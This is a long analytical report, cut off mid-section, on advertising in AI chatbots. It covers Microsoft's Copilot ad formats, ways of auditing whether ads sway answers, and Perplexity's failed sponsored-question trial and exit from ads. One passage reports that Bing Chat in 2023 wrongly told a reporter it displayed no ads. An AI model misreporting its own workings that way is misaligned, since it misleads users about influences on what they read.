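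According to MediaPost's *Microsoft Brand Agent Rolls Out In April, Powered By Copilot*, the information in a showroom comes from the company's website and from reviews on specific other sites. The reviews make the showroom more useful than a brochure, but it matters who chooses the sites, because a carmaker that could choose them would presumably leave out any that reviewed its cars badly. Microsoft did not explain in its announcement how the sites are chosen.

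The split screen raises a further labelling problem. An ordinary ad block has clear boundaries and the user can scroll past it, but in a showroom the user talks to Copilot beside the advertiser's material and may ask whether a rival's car is better. Microsoft wrote that the sponsored content "complements the organic experience", so Copilot's side should remain independent. The user would need a clear label on the brand's side throughout the visit, and some way to tell whether Copilot's answers used the brand's text.

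Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, use the term "behavioural redirection" for ads that steer what a user does next without necessarily changing any information. They give Perplexity's sponsored questions as one of the few examples in actual use. Copilot's invitation to enter a showroom also fits this description, since it offers to take the user to an advertiser when they would otherwise have typed another question.

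Microsoft planned to start the pilot in April 2025. By 12 June it was under way in the United States, but Mercedes-Benz USA was still developing its ad, according to Microsoft Advertising's *Cannes Lions 2025* (2025). Three weeks later Schumacher said the format had "launched" at June's Cannes Lions advertising festival, although it was still a pilot. WebFX reported in February 2026 that only selected advertisers could use it. Microsoft Advertising's *An ads ecosystem built for the AI era* (2026), a long list of new products and pilots published that April, does not include Showroom ads. Microsoft may still be testing them, but there is no sign of a general release.

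#### Dynamic filters

Dynamic filters let users narrow the choice of ads without typing another question. Someone who sees ads for running shoes, for example, could limit them to wide shoes or to those under $100.

The filters save effort, but Microsoft describes them as a way to refine ads, so users would apparently still choose only among advertised products. A user who selects "wide" and "under $100" and sees two shoes could easily conclude that only two such shoes exist. The comparison tables that Microsoft announced in 2023 had the same weakness.

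Microsoft said it would begin testing the filters in English-language markets in March 2025. Its April 2026 list does not include them either, and they seem never to have gone beyond the pilot under that name.

#### Brand agents

The third idea had appeared in the October announcement as "brand voice". MediaPost's *Microsoft Launches Targeted Ads, Metrics, Diagnostics In Copilot AI Platform* reports that Paul Longo, Microsoft's general manager for AI in ads, expected companies to build their own copilots. He expected Copilot to bring them into a conversation when a user wanted product recommendations. By March 2025 Microsoft was calling these company copilots brand agents and planned to put them in Showroom ads, where they would answer questions like a salesperson.

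Brand agents got further than the two ad formats, but Microsoft first tested them on companies' own websites. The first went live in June 2025 for the clothing company Brava Fabrics, and Microsoft trained it on the company's catalogue, brand guidelines and tone of voice. Microsoft later offered brand agents to merchants who use the online shop system Shopify. They could join a waiting list through Clarity, Microsoft's website analytics tool, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft launches checkout inside Copilot as AI commerce battle intensifies*.

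Visitors to a shop's own website know who is speaking to them. Inside Copilot, a brand agent would be a second AI agent in the conversation, acting for the seller, so it would need a more prominent label than on the brand's site. In June 2025 Microsoft still described agents that other agents could call into a conversation as a future development.

### Checking that ads do not influence answers

In the March 2025 announcement, Microsoft also wrote that organic responses are "never influenced by sponsored content". It said that sponsored content is clearly marked and appears only when it is highly relevant and comes from trusted sources.

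Although Microsoft promised that ads would not affect Copilot's answers, the answers and the rest of the conversation do affect the ads. If Copilot praises a camera, an ad for that camera may appear directly below the answer. The maker then benefits from independent praise without Microsoft breaking its promise.

Anyone with a Copilot account can check the visible part of the promise by looking at where the ads appear and how Microsoft labels them. In May 2026, Qiu and Mei of the University of Michigan classed Copilot's ads as separate from the organic response. But they relied on Microsoft's documentation, so their classification does not independently confirm what users see.

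A newer feature, Offer Highlights, makes the separation less certain. DesignRush's *Microsoft AI Max Places Search Ads Inside Copilot Responses* describes the feature as showing details such as free shipping "inside Copilot conversations" as part of the flow of the response. These paid details could appear within the answer, which would break with the 2024 design, or in the ad block, which is also inside the conversation. The ad block is more likely because Microsoft has often described its ads as separate, but a screenshot of the whole response would settle the question.

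Influence on the answer itself is much harder to check. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. The first term is the probability that the chatbot recommends the product, or that the user selects it, with a commercial intervention π. The second is the same probability without any intervention. If Copilot recommended a tent in 30% of its answers with the advertising system on and 20% with it off, the influence would be 10 percentage points.

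An outsider who sees the tent in an answer has seen only one case of the first kind. To detect the influence, they would need many answers of both kinds, because Copilot's replies vary between attempts. With 100 answers of each kind, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 points, so a 10-point gap could easily be chance. With 1,000 of each, the margin would fall to about 4 points and the same gap would be convincing.

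The larger problem is finding answers that advertising has not influenced. Microsoft's help page says that people without a Microsoft 365 subscription might see ads in Copilot, which suggests that subscribers do not. An outsider could therefore ask the same questions from both kinds of account and compare the answers. But the answers might differ because subscribers get a different model or settings. And if advertisers' payments affected the search results that both versions use, both sets of answers would be equally biased, and comparing them would not reveal the bias.

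A tent maker could run a better test by switching its Microsoft campaigns on and off in randomly chosen weeks and asking Copilot the same camping questions throughout. If Copilot recommended its tents more often in the weeks with ads, that would be strong evidence against Microsoft's principle. Finding no difference would suggest that the company's own spending didn't affect the answers, but it would not rule out a broader bias. Qiu and Mei give the example of an answer that steers people towards buying a treadmill without naming a brand. Such an answer helps treadmill makers as a group and might not change if one company paused its ads.

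Qiu and Mei also point out that payment could influence which documents a chatbot retrieves before it writes an answer. The answer would look organic, and detecting the bias would require access to the search index or ranking scores, which outside auditors usually do not have. There is no evidence that Microsoft does this, and doing so would violate its principle. But only Microsoft, or an auditor with access to its systems, could confirm that it does not.

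Monks, a marketing agency, reports that Kelton Lynn, Microsoft's vice president for monetisation experience, described a structural wall between Copilot's organic answers and the advertising engine. Users can ask Copilot, "Why is this ad here?" The reply may explain how the ad relates to the conversation, but it cannot show whether the ad affected the answer above it. In 2023 Bing Chat wrongly told a reporter that it did not display ads in the chat, so a chatbot's explanation of its own advertising is unreliable unless Microsoft gives the model the actual reasons the ad was selected.

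## 2025: what Perplexity's advertisers found

While Microsoft was redesigning its ads, many companies that considered Perplexity's new sponsored questions held off on buying them. Digiday's *Ads might have just hit Perplexity AI* explains why, based on interviews with eight advertising executives in November 2024, the month the first ads appeared.

### A high price for a line of text

Three of the eight executives had seen CPMs between $30 and $60. In August, a source inside Perplexity had put the figure at "north of $50", which is within that range, but the price was not fixed.

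Ryan Bopp of the agency Eden Collective said that Netflix had launched its ads at similar or higher prices and had since lowered them to fill its advertising space. AdExchanger (2024) noted that Netflix had started at a minimum of $60 and was down to around $30 by then, for an ad that filled a television screen for 30 seconds. Bopp said a display ad on a very good website cost around $7, so Perplexity was charging four to nine times as much for a question that readers could easily scroll past.

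Buyers also disliked CPM pricing itself. A shop that knows 3% of its visitors buy something can work out what a click is worth, but it has no similar way to price a suggested question. One search specialist concluded from the pricing that people would "likely not click out" of Perplexity as often as they do from ordinary search. Michelle Merklin of the agency Tinuiti said Perplexity was discouraging advertisers from thinking in terms of clicks.

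The other main worry was that News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal, had sued Perplexity in October. One executive's clients liked the idea of reaching people researching their type of product, but were "100% concerned about association with the platform" and did not want to be first.

The timing was also poor. Michael Cohen of Horizon Media pointed out that advertisers want to reach many people in the last quarter of the year, but Perplexity had a small audience. Election campaigns had already pushed up ad prices that autumn, and there was one fewer weekend than usual between Black Friday and Christmas.

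Perplexity replied that some of these concerns were "inaccurate", without specifying which, and invited brands to talk to it directly. Some ad buyers supported Perplexity for reasons other than price. Chad Stoller of Universal McCann, one of the launch partners, said that the value of an innovation can't always be measured straight away, and shared no results. Robert Kurtz of Basis Technologies said that early advertisers got direct access to Perplexity's team and a say in how the product developed. That access may have been worth more to a large agency than the ads.

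### Fewer than a dozen advertisers

Perplexity launched its ads without an experienced ad salesperson. Ad buyers dealt mainly with Andrew Beck, who had worked in business development at Uber and other companies. In December 2024 Perplexity hired Taz Patel as head of advertising and shopping. Patel had co-founded Captiv8, which connects brands with social media influencers. He had started out about 15 years earlier selling pop-under ads, which open in a window behind the page.

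Patel described Perplexity's advertising business at a conference in New York in March 2025. AdExchanger reported that Perplexity had "less than a dozen" advertisers and that a second group would join "pretty soon". Patel said advertising was still in the "product stage" and the small team wanted to test everything before expanding. Its first priority was to avoid spoiling the search experience, since people came to Perplexity for answers.

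Patel said large brands were approaching Perplexity but tended to bring the keywords and blocklists they used in ordinary search, and "it doesn't work that way". This is surprising, because seven months earlier Perplexity had told advertisers in its pitch deck that they could block terms. It may have kept that option for its first partners, but Patel was no longer using it as a selling point.

Advertisers also had no say in how Perplexity described their products in search results, according to Ad Age reporting summarised in AdExchanger's *Breaking Up Google is Hard To Do; Eyes On Epsilon* (2025). They could not pay to appear more often or choose which product reviews Perplexity might use. Some wanted more prominent logos but could not get them.

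Most of these restrictions are good for users. They are also some evidence that Perplexity never delivered the "locked answers" in its deck, which were supposed to reassure brands about how it would portray them. The evidence is not conclusive, since "search results" could mean only the organic answers.

The second group of advertisers is hard to identify. In May, two months after Patel's announcement, one executive told Digiday that the ads had not expanded beyond the pilot group. Tripadvisor, which was not among the partners named at launch, appears in an October account of the programme. It may have joined later, or it may have been a client of one of the agencies.

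### Half a year in

Digiday's *Perplexity has offered ads for half a year* (May 2025) draws on conversations with six media buyers, who wanted a larger audience and proof that the ads worked. Bopp's agency had not bought any ads, and Bopp cited limited scale, unproven returns, brand safety and the CPM. Another executive's team had spent a "minimal" amount, partly because an uncertain economy made clients less willing to experiment. Kurtz's clients were interested but not ready to spend.

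Perplexity had about 22 million active users, compared with about 400 million for ChatGPT. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results, had more than 1.5 billion. A small audience deters agencies because each new platform requires about the same work on contracts, approvals and reports, whether the client spends $5,000 or $5 million.

But the size of Perplexity's audience only partly explains the shortage. Perplexity handled 780 million queries in May 2025. If 1% of them had carried an ad at a $50 CPM, that would have produced 7.8 million showings and $390,000 that month. Perplexity showed ads only in the United States, so not all of those queries were available, but it could still have offered buyers far more showings than it did.

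Several buyers hoped for ads that led more directly to a purchase. Kurtz expected much more interest if Perplexity introduced them, but Shevelenko, the company's chief business officer, had indicated to Digiday in January that they were some way off.

The nearest alternative was Perplexity's Merchant Program, which also began in November 2024. Retailers could give Perplexity their product details without paying commission, so that it had accurate prices and delivery information when users asked for shopping advice. One agency had discussed the program with Perplexity for a large client, but said progress had been slow.

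The programme also made it harder to tell paid content from unpaid, apparently even for a trade journalist. A search for an affordable mattress in March 2025 produced what AdExchanger called "shoppable ads" for Walmart and three other retailers. Patel said that shopping was now part of the advertising team's work, "both organic and paid". Merchants could take part for free, so the mattress listings may not have been ads.

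At an investment bank's conference in New York, Patel said Perplexity was not trying to build an automated bidding system like those of Google and Amazon, but to "redefine this and do it from scratch". An executive who had heard Patel speak in February found the account of the ad business "very early and conceptual". Shevelenko responded to such doubts by saying that whoever displaced Google would do so by constantly experimenting, as Perplexity was doing, and that the businesses working with Perplexity already understood this.

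### What advertisers could measure

In October 2025, two ad buyers told Adweek that they had trouble tracking how their Perplexity ads performed. According to EMARKETER's *Perplexity steps away from its advertising goals without measurable monetization results*, they struggled to track click-through rate and return on ad spend. Return on ad spend is the sales revenue traced to an ad divided by the ad's cost, so an advertiser that spends $5,000 on an ad and traces $15,000 of sales to it has a return of 3.

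The problem with click-through rates is unexpected, because Perplexity had promised in its deck to report both impressions and clicks on sponsored questions, and the rate is just clicks divided by impressions. Perplexity may not have given these buyers the promised reports. The buyers may also have wanted to know how many people reached their own websites, or may have been unwilling to rely on numbers that only Perplexity had counted.

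Return on ad spend was always going to be difficult, because of what happens after the click. In ordinary search, an advertiser can usually trace an online sale like this:

1. The user clicks on the ad and arrives at the shop's website. The link contains a code that identifies the ad.
2. The shop's software stores the code in the user's browser.
3. If the user buys something, the software on the order page reports the sale together with the code.

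Clicking a sponsored question breaks this chain at the first step, because it opens another Perplexity answer. If someone reads about the desserts at Whole Foods and later buys a cake there, nothing connects the purchase to the ad. If the user follows a link from the answer to the shop's site, the shop may see that the visitor came from Perplexity. But unless the link carries its own code, the shop can't tell whether the visitor came through the sponsored question or an ordinary answer.

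Advertisers can judge an ad without tracing individual sales, for example by running it in some cities but not others and comparing store sales, but this method needs a large campaign. If Whole Foods spent $5,000 at a $50 CPM, it would buy 100,000 impressions. If one impression in 1,000 led to an extra $30 purchase, the ads would bring in $3,000 spread over hundreds of stores, which would be impossible to distinguish from normal weekly changes in sales.

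Another way is to ask people who have and have not seen the ad whether they would consider the brand. Such a survey would have suited an ad meant to build awareness, but Perplexity did not list one among the measures in its deck.

EMARKETER advised marketers to pause planned spending on AI search until they could measure the ads and see evidence that they worked. No advertiser has published a click-through rate or a sales figure for sponsored questions, so there is no good evidence either way about how well the format worked.

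### The $20,000 figure

Articles about Perplexity's ads often mention that they earned just $20,000 in 2024, a figure that the technology news site The Information reported in September 2025. Wallstreetcn's summary of that report, *The slogan "Disrupt Google" is loud, and the financing valuation is high* (2025), gives it as advertising revenue for the fourth quarter of 2024. Other articles, such as Influencer Marketing Hub's *Perplexity’s Ad Pause Exposes the Challenges of Monetizing Generative Search*, apply it to the whole year. The two are consistent because Perplexity showed no ads before mid-November 2024.

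The Information's earlier report *For Google Challenger Perplexity, Growth Comes at a High Cost*, which draws on Perplexity's financial documents, puts the company's total 2024 revenue at $34 million. Advertising therefore supplied about 0.06% of revenue.

At a $50 CPM, $20,000 pays for 400,000 showings. At the $30 and $60 CPMs that buyers had heard, it pays for about 667,000 and 333,000. All three figures are tiny compared with the 230 million monthly queries Perplexity claimed in its deck, and that number had doubled to 460 million by December, according to The Information's *What’s Helping Perplexity’s 60% Gross Profit Margin*. Even if all 400,000 showings had fallen in December, only about one query in 1,150 would have carried a paid ad.

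Eligible users saw ads more often than this, because Perplexity showed them only in the United States. If a fifth of the December questions came from there (an invented proportion), the rate would be about one in 230. Perplexity may also have shown its first partners' ads for free or at a discount, which the revenue would not reflect.

The programme ran for only about seven weeks of 2024, so it is fairer to compare its revenue with the cost of the non-paying users it was meant to fund than with a full year's revenue. Perplexity spent $33 million that year on web services for these users, including those on trial subscriptions. At the year's average rate, seven weeks of that spending comes to about $4.4 million, and the ads covered less than half a percent of it.

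There is some evidence that ad revenue then fell. Jesse Dwyer, Perplexity's head of communications, said in September 2025 that advertising made up less than 0.01% of the company's "nine-figure revenues", according to Digiday's *When it comes to Perplexity’s ad business*. If that means yearly revenue of $100 million to $1 billion, ads were bringing in less than $100,000 a year, and less than $10,000 if revenue was at the bottom of that range. At the pace of the first seven weeks, they would have brought in about $150,000 a year. Dwyer may have been speaking loosely, but his statement is inconsistent with growth in ad revenue.

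Perplexity turned away most of the advertisers who approached it, so its small revenue does not by itself show that advertisers rejected the format. Dwyer said it had accepted fewer than 0.5% of those who asked directly. Wallstreetcn reported that applicants numbered in the thousands. If there were 2,000, 0.5% would be ten, which fits Patel's "less than a dozen". Dan Roberts of the agency Assembly Global confirmed that Perplexity had rejected some of its clients.

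But companies could ask to advertise without committing to spend anything, and some would probably have lost interest once they heard the price. The buyers who declined had mostly objected to the price, the audience or the lack of proof. Perplexity was probably short of both willing buyers and ad space to sell them, and the revenue figure can't show which shortage mattered more.

### What publishers received

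With so little ad revenue, publishers could not earn much from their share of it. Perplexity never announced the percentage, but two publishing executives told Digiday that it was capped at 25%. Digiday's *How Perplexity calculates publishers’ share of ad revenue* explains that the cap applied to the combined share for all partners' pages cited in an answer. If the individual shares added up to more than the cap, Perplexity reduced the payments.

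If the rate was 10% per page and an answer cited three partners' pages, their shares would add up to 30%. Perplexity would cut the total to 25%, so each page would earn about 8.3%. At a $50 CPM, that is roughly four-tenths of a cent each time an ad appeared. Answers cited four to eight sources on average, but publishers would earn nothing from an ad on an answer that cited no partners.

The cap also limits what publishers could have earned in 2024 to a quarter of $20,000, or $5,000. Perplexity had about 20 partners by the end of the year, so an equal split would have given each at most $250. Influencer Marketing Hub reports that one participating publisher called the income "barely material".

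In August 2025 Perplexity announced Comet Plus, a subscription that offered publishers another source of income. Digiday reported that the company had designed it after feedback from publishers in the ad programme and was making $42.5 million available. Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publisher partnerships, said that publishers could make "millions". It would pay them according to the traffic that came through Comet, its web browser, so their earnings would no longer depend on its ad sales. The ad-sharing programme had dozens of partners by then, according to Axios.

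### Patel's departure and the October pause

On 29 August 2025, Adweek reported that Patel had left after nine months. Investing.com's *Perplexity AI advertising head Taz Patel departs after nine months* (2025) quoted a statement from Ryan Foutty, Perplexity's vice president of business, wishing Patel well. The company did not name a successor. A few days later, Ad Age reported that Perplexity had shelved its advertising plans.

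Buyers were blunter in interviews for Digiday's September article. One had tried to arrange a meeting with Patel on behalf of three clients almost four months earlier and never got one. Another had discussed several global clients with Patel, who then left without a handover, so the buyer had to start again with someone else. Two executives at large advertising groups had also struggled to get time with anyone on the ad team. One buyer thought Perplexity might be "ghosting the whole industry". Agencies such as Universal McCann were themselves doing much of the work of getting advertisers interested in Perplexity.

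Dwyer told Digiday that "nothing has changed in our plans or operations". He said Perplexity had always intended to experiment slowly with a small group over several years and was still doing so. Patel's remarks in March support this account, as does the original plan to accept only one advertiser in each of 15 categories until the end of 2024. But Perplexity could have grown slowly and still replied to agencies. Most of the critics were anonymous and had failed to get what they wanted, so their opinions of Patel deserve some caution. Their accounts of unanswered approaches are more convincing, because several people at different companies described the same thing.

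The policy changed less than a month later. At Advertising Week in New York in early October, Chan said that Perplexity was not "taking any new advertisers" and had no plans for ads in Comet. AdExchanger's *The Collusion Boogeyman; Can Performance AI Resist Rage Bait?* (2025) described this as a pause. It made little practical difference to most applicants, because Perplexity had already been refusing more than 99% of them.

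Chan said the existing sponsored questions were still running, and that Perplexity had not wanted to "inundate our user experience with a ton of ads overnight". Chan also said Perplexity was still expanding the ads "thoughtfully and methodically", which is hard to reconcile with accepting no new advertisers, unless the existing ones were going to buy more. In February 2026, Perplexity argued more fully that ads would damage users' trust in its answers.

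Chan also thought advertisers were moving from search ads aimed at immediate sales to campaigns that build brand awareness. MediaPost's *Perplexity Stops Accepting New Advertisers* reported that Perplexity might explore such campaigns later. Perplexity had already been selling brand awareness since November 2024, but for most of the following year buyers had asked for something else.

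## February 2026: Perplexity gives up advertising

Perplexity executives told reporters at a press roundtable in mid-February 2026 that the company had phased out its ads and had no plans to bring them back. It had stopped taking new advertisers four months earlier. Most coverage relies on the Financial Times, which quoted two executives. Futurism's *Going the Other Way* pointed out that both refused to be named.

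One of them said that "the challenge with ads is that a user would just start doubting everything". The executive argued that people had to believe they were getting the best possible answer to keep using Perplexity and be willing to pay for it. In *Perplexity stops testing advertising*, Goodwin also quotes an executive saying that Perplexity was "in the accuracy business". The company was not exploring new ad deals, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity Rolls Back AI Ads to Prioritize User Experience*.

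### Conflicting reports

Reports disagree about the day of the briefing. Gairola (2026), in *Perplexity Ditches Ads, Targets CEOs, Doctors*, cites Business Insider and dates the roundtable to Monday, 16 February. heise online's *Fear of losing trust* and Jacobs say executives spoke to the Financial Times on Tuesday. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Pulling Sponsored Answers From AI Platform* dates the newspaper's story to late on Tuesday, 17 February. The roundtable was therefore probably on Monday, and some outlets probably mistook the publication date for the date of the conversation.

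They also disagree about when the ads ended. SBC News' *Perplexity abandons ads over user trust in AI* (2026) says the company had been slowly withdrawing them "since late 2024", which cannot be right, because Perplexity launched them in November 2024 and was still promising a second group of advertisers in March 2025. Campaign Asia's *Perplexity pulls the plug on ads, citing trust concerns for AI* says the programme would wind down by the end of 2026. Both outlets probably got the year wrong, since Semafor, Jacobs and heise online all place the wind-down in late 2025.

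No report gives the date of Perplexity's last ad. In early October 2025, Jessica Chan, Perplexity's head of publisher partnerships, said the existing sponsored questions were still running. The Media Leader's *Will AI companies embrace ad models?* reports that Perplexity removed ads from its interface late that year. The last ad therefore probably ran between October and December, although a few could have run into early 2026.

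The decision was less final than headlines using "abandons" and "ditches" suggested. The executive who warned about doubt said only that ads were not fruitful to focus on "right now", and The Media Leader quotes the company as saying it had no plans to revisit them "anytime soon". In Goodwin's summary, Perplexity might return to advertising or might "never ever need to do ads". Anthropic, by contrast, had publicly committed to keeping its chatbot Claude free of ads.

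### The trust explanation

Perplexity had labelled its ads and said they did not affect its answers. The executives argued that this would not be enough. A label identifies the ad, but users still have to take the company's word that the advertiser's money did not influence the answer.

Even honest answers can make a user suspect that a chatbot favours its advertisers. Suppose an honest chatbot would recommend an advertiser's product one time in five by chance, and a biased one would do so three times in five. A user who initially thinks there is a 10% chance of bias should raise that to 25% after one such recommendation and to 50% after two in a row, even if both answers were honest.

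Recommendations of other products should reduce the suspicion again, and a user who kept careful count would on average become slightly less suspicious of an honest chatbot. But few people keep count, and they may remember the answers that looked paid for. Without ads, they would have much less reason to suspect this bias.

Perplexity had shown some of this caution while it was still selling ads. In 2025, Chan and Taz Patel, then its head of advertising, both said the company ran few ads to protect users' experience. Those remarks make it less likely that executives invented the concern in February 2026 to cover a commercial failure.

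The main weakness of Perplexity's explanation is the lack of data. The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"* reports an executive as saying that ads "made users start questioning every answer they received", which would be a finding from Perplexity's own trial. But Semafor and PYMNTS quote the executive as saying that a user "would" start doubting everything, which is a prediction.

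Perplexity could have tested the prediction by showing ads to a random half of its users and comparing how many in each half came back, subscribed or checked the citations. It does not appear to have published any such results, or any other user data from the trial. It showed so few ads that even a careful analysis might have revealed little about the effect of regular advertising. Surveys and experiments by outside researchers are better evidence on this question than Perplexity's statements.

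### The commercial explanation

cafetechinenglish, in *Perplexity wanted to make Google obsolete. What now?*, calls trust the official reason and attributes the retreat to strategic missteps, high prices and returns that advertisers found too uncertain. That matches what ad buyers had been telling the trade press for a year. Ads had brought in about $20,000 in 2024 and, by the company's own account, less than 0.01% of revenue by September 2025.

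The audience was also small for an advertising business. Executives claimed more than 100 million users, while The Deep View's *Perplexity shuns ads for enterprises, devices* (2026) cites about 60 million from Wired, against 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Neither Perplexity figure comes with a definition of a user, so the two may count different things. Both also overstate the audience advertisers could reach, because Perplexity showed ads only in the United States. By November 2026 its largest market was India, where the phone company Airtel had given away a free year of the Pro subscription, according to NDTV Profit's *'We Don't Talk About Finances'*.

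If Perplexity had kept advertising and sold an ad on one query in ten at its original $50 CPM, it would have earned only about $47 million a year at its May 2025 level of use. The one-in-ten rate is a guess and is probably too high.

Subscriptions were already bringing in much more. The executives cited annualised revenue of about $200 million, largely from plans costing $20 to $200 a month. The News International's *AI ad wars begin as Perplexity snubs ChatGPT advertising* reports that the company reached that level by October 2025 and that revenue grew 4.7 times during the year. This implies annualised revenue of roughly $43 million at the start of 2025, which is plausible for a fast-growing company that took in $34 million in 2024.

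At the roundtable, executives also said that Perplexity would concentrate on professional customers, including finance specialists, doctors and chief executives. It would judge itself by revenue and by how much of that revenue it kept, rather than by how many questions it answered. It had five people selling to businesses and planned to hire more. Advertising is less useful to a company that measures its success this way, because advertising revenue grows with the number of questions people ask.

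Free users had been the main reason for selling ads. Perplexity would still offer them a free version with limits on use, according to The News International, and The Deep View reports that the company intended to pay for this version through partnerships with device makers.

This was a considerable change of plan. On a podcast in 2025, Srinivas, the chief executive, had said that advertising would become a bigger source of revenue than subscriptions and business customers "if we crack it". That condition suggests that, a year or less before the announcement, he saw advertising as a problem Perplexity might solve rather than as incompatible with a trustworthy answer engine.

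### Why both can be true

The executive's statement about trust was also about money, because it linked users' confidence to their willingness to pay. The September 2025 figure allows for ad revenue of at most about $20,000 a year, which is 0.01% of $200 million. A subscriber paying $20 a month brings in $240 a year, so if ads did earn $20,000, losing 84 such subscribers would cancel out that revenue. If the whole $200 million had come from $20 monthly subscriptions, those 84 would have been about one subscriber in 10,000.

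Perplexity therefore needed little evidence that ads put people off. A reasonable suspicion was enough, and only an enormous experiment could have detected such a small loss of subscribers. If ads had been earning $50 million a year, they would have had to drive away about a quarter of subscribers to cancel out that revenue, and executives would have wanted proof before dropping them. Trust may well have been a sincere reason, but Perplexity gave up little revenue by acting on it.

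Neither explanation accounts for the announcement's timing. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February, a week before the roundtable, and Anthropic had just mocked the idea in its Super Bowl commercials. The Decoder called Perplexity's timing "a bit of a marketing play" and compared it with the company's earlier offers to buy TikTok and Google's Chrome browser. That explains well why executives spoke up in February, but not why Perplexity gave up advertising, since it had stopped taking new advertisers in October.

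The two explanations predict different behaviour. If trust mattered most, Perplexity should stay out of advertising even when ads would be profitable, and refuse other payments that give it a reason to favour one product over another. If money mattered most, it should return to ads once its audience is large enough or its subscriptions stop growing, and meanwhile look for less visible ways to charge the companies it recommends.

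### Shopping without paid listings

Shopping is the best place to look for such payments. In November 2024 Srinivas told Fortune (2024) that adding sponsored questions to the shopping feature was "a natural choice for us to explore". Perplexity's help page *What is Shop like a Pro?*, from about January 2025, says that advertisers cannot pay for product listings but "can ask a sponsored question where their product is included in an answer". This sounds like more influence than Perplexity suggested when it launched its ads, when it said only that brands would not write or edit the answers.

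In November 2025 Perplexity replaced this feature with Instant Buy, which is free to users in the United States. When a user asks for something like "sofas under $500", Perplexity shows cards with product details. The user can order from cards that have an Instant Buy button without leaving the site. PayPal (2025), which handles the payments, explains that the retailer remains the "merchant of record", the business legally responsible for the sale, and receives the money directly.

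In early February 2026, Perplexity's help page for the new feature, *What is Instant Buy?*, still answered "No" to whether product listings are sponsored, but it no longer included the sentence about sponsored questions. The omission is consistent with Perplexity ending the ads, though the company may have cut the sentence simply because it was rewriting the page.

Perplexity could also take a commission on purchases. A commission leaves every listing technically unpaid, but it gives the company a reason to recommend products from shops that pay it. When Perplexity announced its shopping tool, it did not disclose whether it would earn anything from transactions, according to The Keyword's *Perplexity to launch free AI shopping tool for U.S. users*. In February 2026 it said it took no cut. This is the best evidence for the trust explanation, because commissions would have been much easier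 to collect than advertising revenue. But a young shopping service may also forgo commissions until it has attracted retailers.

Unpaid listings may still favor some merchants. Perplexity says on the help page that it ranks products by relevance and ratings, and that merchants who supply more detail about their products are more likely to be recommended. Shopify sends its merchants' product data to Perplexity automatically, and PayPal offers a similar service. A small shop that uses neither could appear less often even if its product is better.

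The exact effect is hard to judge from outside. AdExchanger's *Perplexity Takes Its AI Search Engine Out On A Shopping Trip* quotes Patel as saying that when brands asked how to appear in answers, the reply was "We don't disclose that". Srinivas told Fortune in 2024 that he did not fully understand how the system steered shoppers towards certain products. Perplexity can promise unpaid listings much more confidently than fair recommendations.

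### Perplexity's position at the end of 2026

There is no sign that Perplexity had returned to advertising by early December 2026. In November, NDTV's *Perplexity CEO Aravind Srinivas Says "Don't Talk Finances"* described Perplexity's business as subscriptions, services for companies and access for software developers, and did not mention ads.

Srinivas announced on 16 November that Perplexity's annual recurring revenue, which projects the current rate over 12 months, had passed $1 billion, up from less than $250 million at the start of the year. He attributed much of the growth to Perplexity Computer, an AI agent that carries out tasks for professionals and for which heavy users pay extra. Perplexity had little need for ads while sales were growing this fast, so the absence of ads fits both explanations.

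In August 2026 Perplexity also confirmed that it was blocking a new kind of ad sold by Time, one of the first publishers to join Perplexity's ad-sharing programme. Time offers versions of its web pages in markdown, a plain text format that is easy for software to read. Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time's ads served to AI agents, calling them 'deceptive'* explains that an advertising technology firm, Mobian, turned a brand's brief into questions and answers and inserted them into these pages. Mobian then tracked how often and how favourably AI search engines used the material. The first buyers were Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute.

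Time had put the label "sponsored content" at the top of the page, but an answer engine may use a sentence from the page without the label and present a bank's claim about itself as a fact from Time. Perplexity called the ads deceptive and warned that publishers using them could lose standing in its search index. It did not explain how it defined "deceptive". Jonah Goodhart, Mobian's chief executive, objected that models get facts about brands wrong and that current information from the brands would improve the answers.

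Perplexity had made a similar argument in 2024, when it offered advertisers "locked answers" approved in advance. Its later position is stricter and is consistent with the executives' claim that labels are not enough. The position was also easy to take, because Perplexity earned nothing from Time's ads and had good reason to keep control of what went into its answers.

Giving up ads also ended the income that Perplexity had promised in 2024 to share with publishers, leaving them with a share of its Comet Plus subscription revenue. In March 2026, Perplexity added a licensing programme for professional and peer-reviewed sources, starting with health and finance. CNN sued Perplexity for copyright infringement on 28 May. Chan gave a talk to the industry the same day, in which Digiday's *Media Briefing* counted at least a dozen uses of "trust" and "trustworthiness".

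Srinivas said in November that Perplexity might file to go public in the first quarter of 2027. A filing would probably show how much of its revenue comes from subscriptions and whether any comes from retailers. Shareholders may also press the company to earn more from its free users, which would make its February 2026 decision to give up advertising harder to keep than it has been during a year of rapid growth.

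## 2025 to November 2026: what Microsoft reported about Copilot ads

Perplexity left almost no record of how its ads performed. Microsoft kept its ads in Copilot and, from March 2025, published favourable figures about them. The figures all came from Microsoft's own data and appeared in posts written for advertisers.

| Published | Microsoft's figure | Compared with | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
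| March 2025 | Ad relevance 25% better | Ordinary search | "Microsoft internal data" |
| July 2025 | Twice the click-through rate, 53% more purchases | Not stated | Not stated |
| August 2025 | Click-through rate 73% higher, conversion rate 16% higher | Ordinary search | Microsoft's own sites, February to May 2025 |
| August 2025 | 53% more purchases within 30 minutes | Apparently the 30 minutes before using Copilot | Edge users, 21 to 31 December 2024 |
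| August 2026 | "Engagement" 101% higher | Ordinary search ads | June to August 2025 |
| November 2026 | 21% more purchases after using Copilot | Not stated | Not stated |

Microsoft did not say how many users or ads any of these figures covered. It also did not mention randomly assigning people to see an ad or not.

The relevance figure is the hardest to interpret because Microsoft Advertising did not define its "ad relevance metrics". It credited the improvement to Copilot's use of the whole conversation. But Copilot also shows ads only when they are highly relevant, which alone would raise the average. For example, ten ads with relevance scores of 1 through 10 average 5.5. Showing only those that score above 5 raises the average to 8 without making any ad a better match.

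### More clicks per ad

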